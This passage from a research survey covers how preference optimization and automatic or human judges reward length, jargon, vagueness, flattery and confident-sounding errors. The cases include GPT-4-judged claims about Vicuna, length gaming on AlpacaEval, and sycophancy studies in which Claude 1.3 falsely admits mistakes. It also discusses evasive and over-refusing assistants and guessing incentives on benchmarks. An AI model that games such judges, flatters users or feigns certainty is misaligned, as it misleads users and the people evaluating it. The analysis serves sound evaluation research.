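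*Constitutional AI* replaced the human harmlessness comparisons with judgments by a language model. First, a helpful assistant answered harmful requests, then criticized and rewrote its answers according to principles drawn from a list of 16. The team fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. A language model then compared pairs of the new model's answers using another list of 16 principles. The team trained the reward model on these comparisons and on human comparisons for helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning.

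Crowdworkers made about 18,000 comparisons between 24 versions of the old and new assistants. They rated the new assistants significantly more harmless than the old ones, which were trained on human feedback, and not much less helpful. But the test favored the new method because workers were now told to mark down evasive replies, and the old assistants had learned from comparisons that rewarded them.

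The paper also states that the new assistant is "virtually never evasive" and supports this with sample answers. A more direct test would be to ask harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones and count the refusals.

Training too long against the new reward model also made the assistant overly harsh with users or led it to add stock phrases of comfort to most of its replies to provocative prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, it said no and explained why, then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are," and offered to listen.

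### Losing the ability to express doubt

Preference optimization can also make a model sound more certain than it is. Anthropic tested its April 2022 reward model on pairs of answers that its researchers had ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The reward model chose the better answer 86% of the time, while people in an outside test had averaged 75%. However, it was confidently wrong on three pairs, each time preferring a fluent answer that contained misinformation to an admission of ignorance.

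In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work. One reply apologized for not knowing and suggested Google. The other explained the Electoral College in detail, but said there are 270 electors and a candidate needs 250 of them. There are actually 538, and a candidate needs 270. The reward model scored the second reply much higher.

Crowdworkers' habits may explain this. Bai, Jones and colleagues had told them that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. Three examples are too few to show how common the error is, especially since researchers wrote the misleading election answer and the reward model had trained only on model-written text. The honest reply was also useless, so a judge who missed the mistakes in the other answer would have had good reason to prefer that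 one.

#### Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% should be right. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 plotted the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The model was well calibrated before, and less so afterwards. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the two plots.

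Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining produces good calibration. It penalizes a model for every probability that is too high or too low. If the model could improve its predictions just by scaling its confidence up or down, training would already have made that change. Reinforcement learning against a reward model doesn't correct confidence in this way.

Under the reweighting rule for RLHF, a model can become more confident without gaining knowledge. Suppose it gives option A a probability of 60% and option B 40%, and A is correct in 60% of such cases. The reward model scores A one point higher. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of A by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4, and raises its probability to 92%, although A is still correct only 60% of the time. This is one way GPT-4 could have lost its calibration, but the plots do not show the cause.

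The plots also show probabilities, not wording. A model may be well calibrated when choosing among four lettered answers and still write every explanation in the same confident tone.

RLHF does not always make models less truthful. It raised the scores of Anthropic's larger models on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, and Kalai and colleagues cite other work in which preference optimization reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in models' outputs.

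### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks help sustain language models' overconfidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

On most tests, guessing is the best strategy. If a model's guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average under right-or-wrong grading, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so even a wild guess is worth making. TruthfulQA's truthfulness score has the opposite fault. "No comment" always earns the full point and a guess earns only p on average, so to maximize its score, a model should never answer unless it is certain.

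Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10. Judging by its instructions, an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer with invented facts. They argue that adding a few hallucination tests would not help much if guessing still earned a model higher scores on all the other benchmarks.

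They propose to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score of a guess is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for 90%. Because the threshold is explicit, a model that knows how reliable its guesses are can do well at every setting.

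The calculation shows what a model should do to maximize its score, but not how much of the overconfidence in actual models comes from benchmarks. That share depends on how closely developers train toward the benchmarks. The reward model's preference for the wrong account of the Electoral College came instead from human comparisons, which did not grade answers as right or wrong.

### Jargon, vagueness and other features people like less

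A vague answer also avoids commitment, but it doesn't admit ignorance. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models and LLM judges favor vagueness, length, list structure, jargon and flattery more than people do.

For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote answers to exaggerate it, then rewrote the results to remove it, so that both answers in each pair were GPT-4o rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority vote determined the preferred answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared these preferences with those of four reward models, all trained on the same public comparison dataset, and three commercial models acting as judges.

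The reward models chose the longer answer 60% of the time, compared with 34% for people, and the answer with more jargon 48% of the time, compared with 21%. They chose the vague answer about 61% of the time. The reward models contradicted the human majority in 39% of pairs on average, and in more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. When the question was how researchers had studied systems that ask clarifying questions, people preferred an answer with specific technical details, while the reward model preferred a long list of broad themes.

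Reward models and people disagreed less about lists. Both favored the more structured answer about 90% of the time, and they disagreed in only about 13% of pairs.

People chose the more flattering answer about half the time, the reward models slightly less often, and the LLM judges in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. A developer who relied on such judges could easily mistake flattery for improvement. This risk materialized in April 2025 with a flattering update to GPT-4o.

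Part of the bias was already in the training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people preferred that answer 54% of the time. When only one contained a list, they preferred it 66% of the time. As with length in the WebGPT comparisons, the reward models could turn a slight preference into a general rule.

To correct the biases, the team took answers that people had rejected, added the unwanted feature and retrained the reward models on the new pairs. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness. It fell by 3 points for length and rose by 4 or 5 for lists and flattery, but these changes were within the margin of error. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed.

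The vagueness result needs the most caution because the questions required expert knowledge, and three of the paper's authors judged those pairs themselves. If the result holds, it fits the Electoral College example, since both reward models scored an answer that looked complete but was wrong or empty above one that was honest or specific. However, the two projects used different reward models three years apart, so the common pattern is only suggestive.

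### Separating knowledge, guesses and abstentions

Some newer tests record wrong answers and refusals separately. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the independent evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 difficult factual questions in areas such as law, health and software. Models answer without web search and are instructed to answer only if confident. Another model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

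The main score subtracts the percentage of incorrect answers from the percentage of correct ones:

net score = 100 · (correct − incorrect) / all questions

This corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50% in the scheme of Kalai and colleagues. The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, not among all questions. In the first results, from November 2025, GPT-5 at high effort had a hallucination rate of 81%. It answered 39% of the questions correctly, so the rate applies to the other 61%, and it answered about 49% of all the questions wrongly.

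A model can get a low hallucination rate by refusing too much. In the 100-question example, the version that declined at random has a rate of 25/80, or 31%. The version that declined when unsure has a rate of 25/60, or 42%, although it made the same number of errors and gave twice as many right answers. On an earlier edition of the public leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for a small model called MiniCPM5-1B.

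The net score works better in the example, giving 15 points for declining when unsure and −5 for declining at random. But a model that never answers gets 0, which Jackson and colleagues note would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested. None of those models came close to never answering, and the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions.

#### Results from fall 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* removed questions that had become too easy. The table shows the three models with the highest net scores. Artificial Analysis published the net scores for all three, the accuracy for Claude Fable 5.1, and the hallucination rates for the other two. The remaining values follow from the formulas.

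| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |

Carbon guessed least often and leads on net score, which penalizes an error as much as it rewards a correct answer. Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, and ranking the models by accuracy would reverse the order. Carbon would stay ahead of Fable 5.1 as long as the penalty for an error was more than about half the reward for a correct answer. Fable 5.1 may be the better choice for a user who can easily check every answer.

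Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score was not among the top three, so it answered at most about half of the questions correctly. In November, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Neither rate alone shows how often a user would receive a wrong answer, because that also depends on the model's accuracy.

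In the first results, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, with 36% of its answers correct. More abstention alone cannot explain the rise to 54, because all three leaders in October 2026 answered far more questions correctly, on a harder set. Memorizing the published questions doesn't seem to explain it either, because Artificial Analysis found that 86 models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

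## Open chat models and the automatic judges that overrated them, 2023 to 2024

Artificial Analysis can count a model's errors because its questions have known answers. Most chatbot requests have no known answer, so in 2023 developers increasingly used a stronger language model to grade replies. GPT-4's grades suggested that small open models had nearly caught up with ChatGPT. Models trained with preference optimization later rose on a leaderboard judged by GPT-4, partly by writing longer answers.

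### Vicuna's "90%"

On March 30, 2023, researchers from Berkeley and four other universities released Vicuna, an open chat model with 13 billion parameters. The team, later known as LMSYS, had fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Training cost about $300. The announcement, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), claimed "90%* ChatGPT Quality" in its title. The asterisk marked a note that the figure came from a "fun and non-scientific evaluation with GPT-4".

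The Vicuna team had GPT-4 write 80 questions in eight categories, including role play, coding and mathematics. For each question, GPT-4 then read Vicuna's answer alongside another model's and graded both out of 10. The team added up each model's grades.

| Opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna's total as a share of the opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 135% |
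| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

The last row is the source of the claim about ChatGPT. The ratio of two grades depends on where the scale starts, so it doesn't measure a share of ability. Vicuna averaged 8.0 points per question and ChatGPT 8.7, but even LLaMA, which had no chat training, averaged 6.4. If GPT-4 had given every answer five points fewer, their order would have stayed the same, but Vicuna's score would have dropped to 81% of ChatGPT's. Vicuna's total also varied by 66 points depending on which model GPT-4 compared it with. On 55% of the questions, GPT-4 graded ChatGPT's answer higher than Vicuna's.

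LMSYS warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics, and that Vicuna itself was weak at reasoning and could get facts wrong. Analytics India Magazine's *ChatGPT Clone for Just $300* reported the model's weaknesses and named GPT-4 as the judge, but it also called Vicuna an alternative to GPT-4 and repeated the 90% figure with its asterisk but without the accompanying note. The Decoder's *Vicuna* was more careful. Its headline reported only that GPT-4 liked the chatbot almost as much as ChatGPT, and the text twice called the test "non-scientific".

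One of the five universities was the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. Its announcement, *Collaboration releases Vicuna* (2023), presented the model as a cost-effective rival to ChatGPT whose answers reached "90% of the subjective quality of ChatGPT". In October the university's president, Eric Xing, told the Emirates News Agency that Vicuna had received "around 90% positive feedback", according to Aletihad's *New high-quality chatbot at low cost of $300* (2023). If this was the same figure, it was a ratio of grades given by GPT-4, not a measure of user approval.

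The claim also appeared in a widely read Google memo, published in May by Patel and Ahmad (2023) in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Fortune (2023) identified the memo's author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer. Sernau argued that open models were overtaking Google and OpenAI, and called the best of them "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". He credited Vicuna with "parity" with Bard, putting the word in quotation marks himself, and called the evaluation method "suspect". The Next Platform, a trade publication, covered the memo and presented LMSYS's results as showing how Vicuna "performs" against Bard and ChatGPT.

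Besides GPT-4's grades, Sernau cited human comparisons of ChatGPT with Koala, a Berkeley model that also imitated ChatGPT. In more than half of them, people preferred Koala or had no preference.

### Models that copied ChatGPT's style

Koala's developers soon cast doubt on such votes themselves in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023). They fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using up to 150 million tokens of its conversations. About 70 crowdworkers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

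The team then gave the models tests with known answers. On Natural Questions, which consists of factual questions people typed into Google, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20% before it was trained to imitate ChatGPT and 15% afterwards. ChatGPT scored 31%. The imitation models also failed to improve on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and on HumanEval, a programming test.

Part of the drop on Natural Questions may come from the test's format, which requires an exact match with a short reference answer. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that training on conversations conflicts with such tests. That could explain a decline, but it isn't evidence that the models had gained knowledge. When the team instead trained the same model on 6,000 short questions and answers written by ChatGPT in the style of the test, its score rose to 27%. Imitation could therefore improve factual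 answers if the examples closely matched the task.

The models trained on general conversations mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, the model with the most imitation data 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83%. Imitation training also raised the share of answers in an authoritative tone from 57% to 98%. When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, the imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong.

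Crowdworkers without expertise could easily miss such errors. The team had removed coding requests from the comparison because crowdworkers could not judge them reliably. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowdworkers', with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT, so replacing people with GPT-4 did not solve the problem.

These models learned by copying ChatGPT's answers, without training against a reward model, so their inflated ratings show a weakness in the judges rather than a side effect of a reward model. Imitation did improve the models, which followed instructions much better than LLaMA and produced less toxic text. The error was to take these improvements as evidence that the models also had ChatGPT's knowledge and reasoning ability.

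By June 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* listed GPT-4's grades on a new test called MT-Bench alongside MMLU scores and user votes from Arena, a public site where people choose between two anonymous models' answers.

### Preference optimization on AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval, from Stanford, ranked chat models by an LLM judge's preferences alone. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explains that each model answers 805 requests, and the judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. By 2024, GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the baseline. The judge gives a probability that the evaluated model's answer is better, and the average over all requests is the win rate.

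AlpacaEval's developers originally did not control for length because people in the AlpacaFarm project had shown a preference for longer answers similar to the judge's. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, model developers could exploit the judge's preference much further.

Snorkel AI had a small open model from the French company Mistral write several answers to each request. It ranked the answers with PairRM, an existing reward model, and used DPO to train the Mistral model to prefer the highest-ranked answer to the lowest-ranked one. Snorkel AI presented the model's AlpacaEval score as a "strong result" for this method, but the leaderboard entry also used best-of-16 sampling.

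The table shows five models on the leaderboard of March 2024. The ranks follow from the changes in position that Dubois and colleagues report.

| Model | Mean length in characters | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | 7 → 2 |
| GPT-4 | 1,365 | 23.6% | 38.1% | 11 → 3 |
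| Snorkel's Mistral model, best-of-16 | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | 2 → 10 |
| Contextual AI's Mistral model | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | 3 → 11 |

On the raw leaderboard, Snorkel's model ranked above Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4. Correcting for length reversed this order, but it lowered the Snorkel model's score by only 4.9 points. Most of the reversal came from models with shorter answers gaining points, because the raw score had penalized them for writing less than the baseline. Open models trained with preference optimization lost the most places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers exploiting the length bias, though it does not show that any did so on purpose.

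*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) gives more direct evidence that a change for the worse can raise the raw win rate. In the paper, a model judged its own answers to create comparisons for further training, and a setting limited how much longer the answers could get. Turning this setting off made the answers longer and raised the raw win rate, but lowered the length-controlled win rate.

A rising win rate can also hide uneven progress. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier version of this method that raised the model's overall win rate with every round of training, but not its win rate in mathematics and logical reasoning. The paper concludes that training mainly helped the model make better use of knowledge it already had.

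### Estimating the win rate at equal length

Dubois and colleagues correct the win rate with a logistic regression, which predicts how likely the judge is to prefer a model's answer to the baseline's. For a request x, the prediction is

P(judge prefers the model) = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(ΔL/s) + ψ · γ(x))

where logistic(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), which turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at u = 0. The first term, θ, is the model's general strength relative to the baseline.

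The second term is the effect of length. ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. Tanh rises steeply near zero and levels off at 1, so the first extra sentences count for more than later ones. φ measures how much length affects the judge's choice for this model. In the third term, γ(x) is the request's difficulty for the baseline, and ψ measures how much this difficulty affects the comparison.

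The team estimates γ(x) once from all models together, then fits θ, φ and ψ separately to each model's comparisons, so adding a new model to the leaderboard leaves the existing scores unchanged. To get the length-controlled win rate, they remove the second term by setting ΔL to zero, then average the predictions over all requests. This calculation uses only the existing answers and judgments to estimate how often the judge would have preferred the model if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

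Suppose, as an invented example, that all requests are equally difficult. On half of them, a model's answers are as long as the baseline's, and the judge prefers them 40% of the time. On the other half they are 1,000 characters longer, and the judge prefers them 60% of the time. The raw win rate is 50%. The standard deviation of the length differences is 500, so ΔL/s is 0 for the first half and 2 for the second. Ignoring the regularization that the real method adds, the regression gives

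θ = log(0.4/0.6) = −0.405

φ = (0.405 + 0.405)/tanh(2) = 0.84

With the length term set to zero, the predicted win rate is logistic(−0.405), or 40%, on every request. This is ten points below the 50% that made the model appear level with the baseline.

The regression, like Singhal and colleagues' split of the reward gain, attributes the whole difference to length, even if the model wrote more on the second half because it knew more about those subjects. The method also requires the length difference between the model's answers and the baseline's to vary. If the model's answers were always 1,000 characters longer, the comparisons could not show whether the judge preferred them for their length or content.

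Dubois and colleagues tested how easily a developer could change the score by telling the same models either to be as concise as possible or to answer in as much detail as possible. Each cell shows the raw win rate in percent, followed by the length-controlled win rate.

| Model | Told to be concise | No added instruction | Told to be detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
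| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |

One sentence in the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41 points, and a wordy Claude 2.1 beat a standard GPT-4. With length control, the range fell to about ten points for GPT-4 Turbo and less than one for Mixtral, but it was still 12 points for GPT-4. Some of the remaining difference may be deserved, because a model that tries to be brief can leave out something useful.

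A developer could still try to exploit the correction by cutting off all answers except the best ones, so that short length would seem to explain the losses. This raised a GPT-4 entry from 3.7% to 25.9%, but only to 12.2% with a mild penalty on large values of φ. Researchers also reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% with a constant answer unrelated to the requests. Even so, work on preference optimization continues to use the benchmark, and *SP^2DPO* (2026) reports both the raw and the length-controlled win rate.

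### What agreement with Arena proves

The main evidence for the correction is that it brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Arena's. Across the 38 models on both leaderboards, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they have the same order, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This means the root-mean-square difference between a model's two ranks fell from about 3.8 places to 2.2. The increase in correlation had a p-value of 0.07, so it could be due to chance.

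Arena's voters also favor longer answers, as Arena's own style correction later confirmed. Dubois and colleagues therefore call its ranking a "silver standard" and acknowledge that voters may pay more attention to surface features than to accuracy. If voters had favored length as strongly as GPT-4 did, removing its effect from AlpacaEval should have lowered the correlation with Arena. The correlation rose instead, which suggests that the raw leaderboard rewarded length more than voters did. The higher correlation doesn't show that either ranking measures quality, because a judge with exactly the voters' weaknesses would reach a correlation of 1. A high correlation across models of very different strength also doesn't establish which of two close competitors is better.

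Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, compared AlpacaEval's scores with human votes. They gave GPT-4 Turbo three different instructions and had both people and GPT-4 Turbo compare the resulting answers with its ordinary ones. They also repeated the human comparison using reference answers of similar length.

| Instruction | People | GPT-4 judge | GPT-4 judge, length-controlled | People, similar lengths |
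|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

The raw scores are closer to the first column of human votes than the length-controlled scores are, and Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable. But the length-controlled score estimates what would happen at equal length, so the last column is the fairer comparison. Against that column, the estimate is off by about 2 points for the detailed answers, 6 for the concise ones and 10 for the third instruction, where it removes a lead that people still saw.

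People also preferred the long answers nearly as often as GPT-4 did. Against reference answers of similar length, the third version's win rate exceeded 50% by only about half as much. Human votes alone therefore cannot show whether an answer's extra length was useful.

### Does length add information?

Hu and colleagues argue that the quality a judge perceives depends on how trustworthy an answer is and how much information it contains, not on length itself, though longer answers usually contain more information. When they pasted the same GPT-4 answer three times in a row, it lost to the original more often than it won. Answers full of broad, unrelated details did much worse. Among answers without such faults, detailed ones beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones.

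These tests rule out a judge that merely counts words, as did the longest-of-eight result in the length-only reward experiment, but they do not show that the extra information was useful. Hu and colleagues measure information by conditional entropy, which grows as a text adds varied content, whether or not the reader needs it. In one of their examples, which asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose an answer of several hundred words, while people preferred a much shorter one.

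Their tests of DPO give a better idea of how much of a reported gain depends on length. They scored TÜLU 2, an open chat model, before and after DPO, first against AlpacaEval's usual reference answers and then against references of similar length.

| Model size | Mean length before and after, in words | Gain against usual references | Gain against references of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 204 → 283 | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
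| 13 billion | 193 → 277 | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 70 billion | 184 → 267 | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

Between two thirds and five sixths of the gain remained after the lengths were matched. These shares are approximate because the reference answers also changed, but length clearly does not account for most of the gain. However, GPT-4 was still the judge, and matching the lengths does not correct for its other preferences.

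### Style, errors and measured knowledge

LLM judges can also favor an answer because it comes first or because they wrote it. AlpacaEval randomizes the order of the two answers to counter position bias. Dubois and colleagues found that Mistral Large's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 45.5% when Mistral Large was the judge and 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo was. Self-preference changed the scores in this test but not the ranking of the five models, which was the same with each of three judges.

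In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) examined judges' preferences that remain after controlling for length and randomizing the order of the answers. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 requests on which an LLM judge compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4. They asked the judge for an overall verdict and for ratings of correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Across four judges, a model's style score had an average correlation of 0.999 with its overall score, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. A judge's overall impression may have influenced its style ratings, so this correlation does not prove that style determined the verdict.

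In a stronger test, the team altered all of the best-scoring model's answers in one respect at a time. Making the tone sarcastic cut the model's score by 96%, and compressing the answers cut it by 63%. Changing one important fact in each answer, for example from "always" to "never", cut it by only 13%. These changes are not equal in size, since a new tone affects every sentence and a false fact affects only one. But a false fact can make an answer useless to someone who relies on it, while the sarcastic versions were supposed to keep all the facts.

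Feuer and colleagues then built SOS-Bench from 19 existing tests with known answers, covering world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They used it to compare versions of Llama 3 8B before and after DPO. Each row lists the dataset used for supervised training before DPO.

| First training dataset | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
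| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

World knowledge declined in all three cases by more than the half-point margin of error, and the changes in instruction following were too small to distinguish from chance. But the LLM judge's score rose by half in one case and more than doubled in the other two. A developer who reported only that score would have presented a slightly less knowledgeable model as a large improvement.

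The abstract makes the stronger claim that LLM judges' preferences do not correlate with the three measured qualities, but the Magpie model made a real five-point gain in safety along with its higher judge score. The three DPO runs also used small models and a single preference dataset, and Feuer and colleagues expect that a larger dataset could change the result. The 19 tests don't measure everything users want from a chatbot, such as a clear explanation. Part of the rise on Arena-Hard-Auto may reflect such qualities, but the judge penalized factual errors only mildly, so its score is poor evidence of greater knowledge.

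## Human approval that rose without correctness, 2023 to 2024

People, whom researchers usually ask when they distrust an LLM judge, can also miss errors in confident answers, as crowdworkers did when they compared Koala-style imitation models with ChatGPT. In 2023 and 2024, four research groups measured how well people notice such errors, and one of them tested whether a model can learn to gain human approval without becoming more accurate.

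### Confident wording and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) first compared the overall ratings of texts with their specific faults. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, and a second group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, and much more than factual errors or misstatements of the source text did.

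The team then gave five models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Other answers used simpler or more complex language, or had no added instruction, for 1,500 answers in all. Hosking and colleagues asked the crowdworkers, native English speakers with perfect approval records on the recruiting site Prolific, to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The team also checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

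| Instructed tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found errors half as often in answers with an authoritative tone, but the researchers found no reduction. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so their rates of 20.3% and 24.6% differ by about two answers, and the true rates could easily be equal. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large to be explained by the small sample. The cautious answers probably contained fewer errors, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

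Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, which could mean that people reward an assertive tone or that better answers sound more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models with the same quality rating, but Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence because the models' training also differed in other ways.

### Factual errors against short or ungrammatical answers

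In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji used 40 of the 80 questions from the Vicuna evaluation, leaving out those that required expertise or creative writing. GPT-4 wrote 12 answers to each question, and the researchers edited them where necessary. Some answers were correct, some had factual errors, and others had spelling or grammar mistakes. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words.

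On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 US crowdworkers made 5,280 pairwise comparisons of the versions, with every pair shown in both orders. Twenty experts, each with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged 200 of these comparisons. Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one.

| Version | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 |
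|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| Several minor factual errors, long | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Grammar mistakes, long | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |

One answer with major errors recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day for stress. If ties count as half a win, the crowdworkers' ratings imply that a correct long answer would beat a long one with major errors only 59% of the time, compared with 83% for the experts' ratings.

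According to the abstract, judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were short or ungrammatical. The crowdworkers' ratings support this more clearly for length than for grammar. They give a long answer with major errors a 58% chance of beating a short correct one, but put it only ten rating points above an ungrammatical answer, which is practically a tie. The experts rated both the short answer and the ungrammatical one well above the answer with major errors. Their ratings are rough, since they come from 200 comparisons, or about three for each pair of versions, but they contradict the abstract's general claim.

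Wu and Aji then asked for separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language, which helped GPT-4 but not the crowdworkers. GPT-4 had rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones overall, but on accuracy it rated the short correct ones higher, 1158 to 993. A separate question about accuracy is of little use if the rater does not check the facts. The crowdworkers' accuracy ratings were nearly the same for short correct answers (963) and short answers with several major errors (955).

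### Answers that agree with the user

*Sycophancy* means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five commercial and open assistants they tested. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

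To test whether human preferences encourage this, the team took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic had collected for its 2022 assistant. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A regression on these features correctly predicted which answer people had chosen in 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

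No single feature changed an answer's probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest features, and truthfulness also helped an answer win. The preference for agreement was modest, but reward models can amplify such a preference, as they did with length.

#### Choosing between agreement and correction

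Sharma and colleagues also tested agreement with the user against correctness, using requests that each stated one of 266 common misconceptions and asked for a comment. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored a convincing answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. Part of this may be a preference for detail, because the bare correction gave no reasons. When the correction also explained the mistake, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer. On the hardest misconceptions, those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, the reward model still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

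Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair of answers, one sycophantic and the other a correction with an explanation. They too usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Each sycophantic answer was the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts, so it was probably more persuasive than what a user would ordinarily see. But the crowdworkers did not necessarily hold the misconceptions themselves, and a user who does may be easier to persuade. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the wider literature for not studying how people perceive such answers.

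#### Optimizing against the reward model

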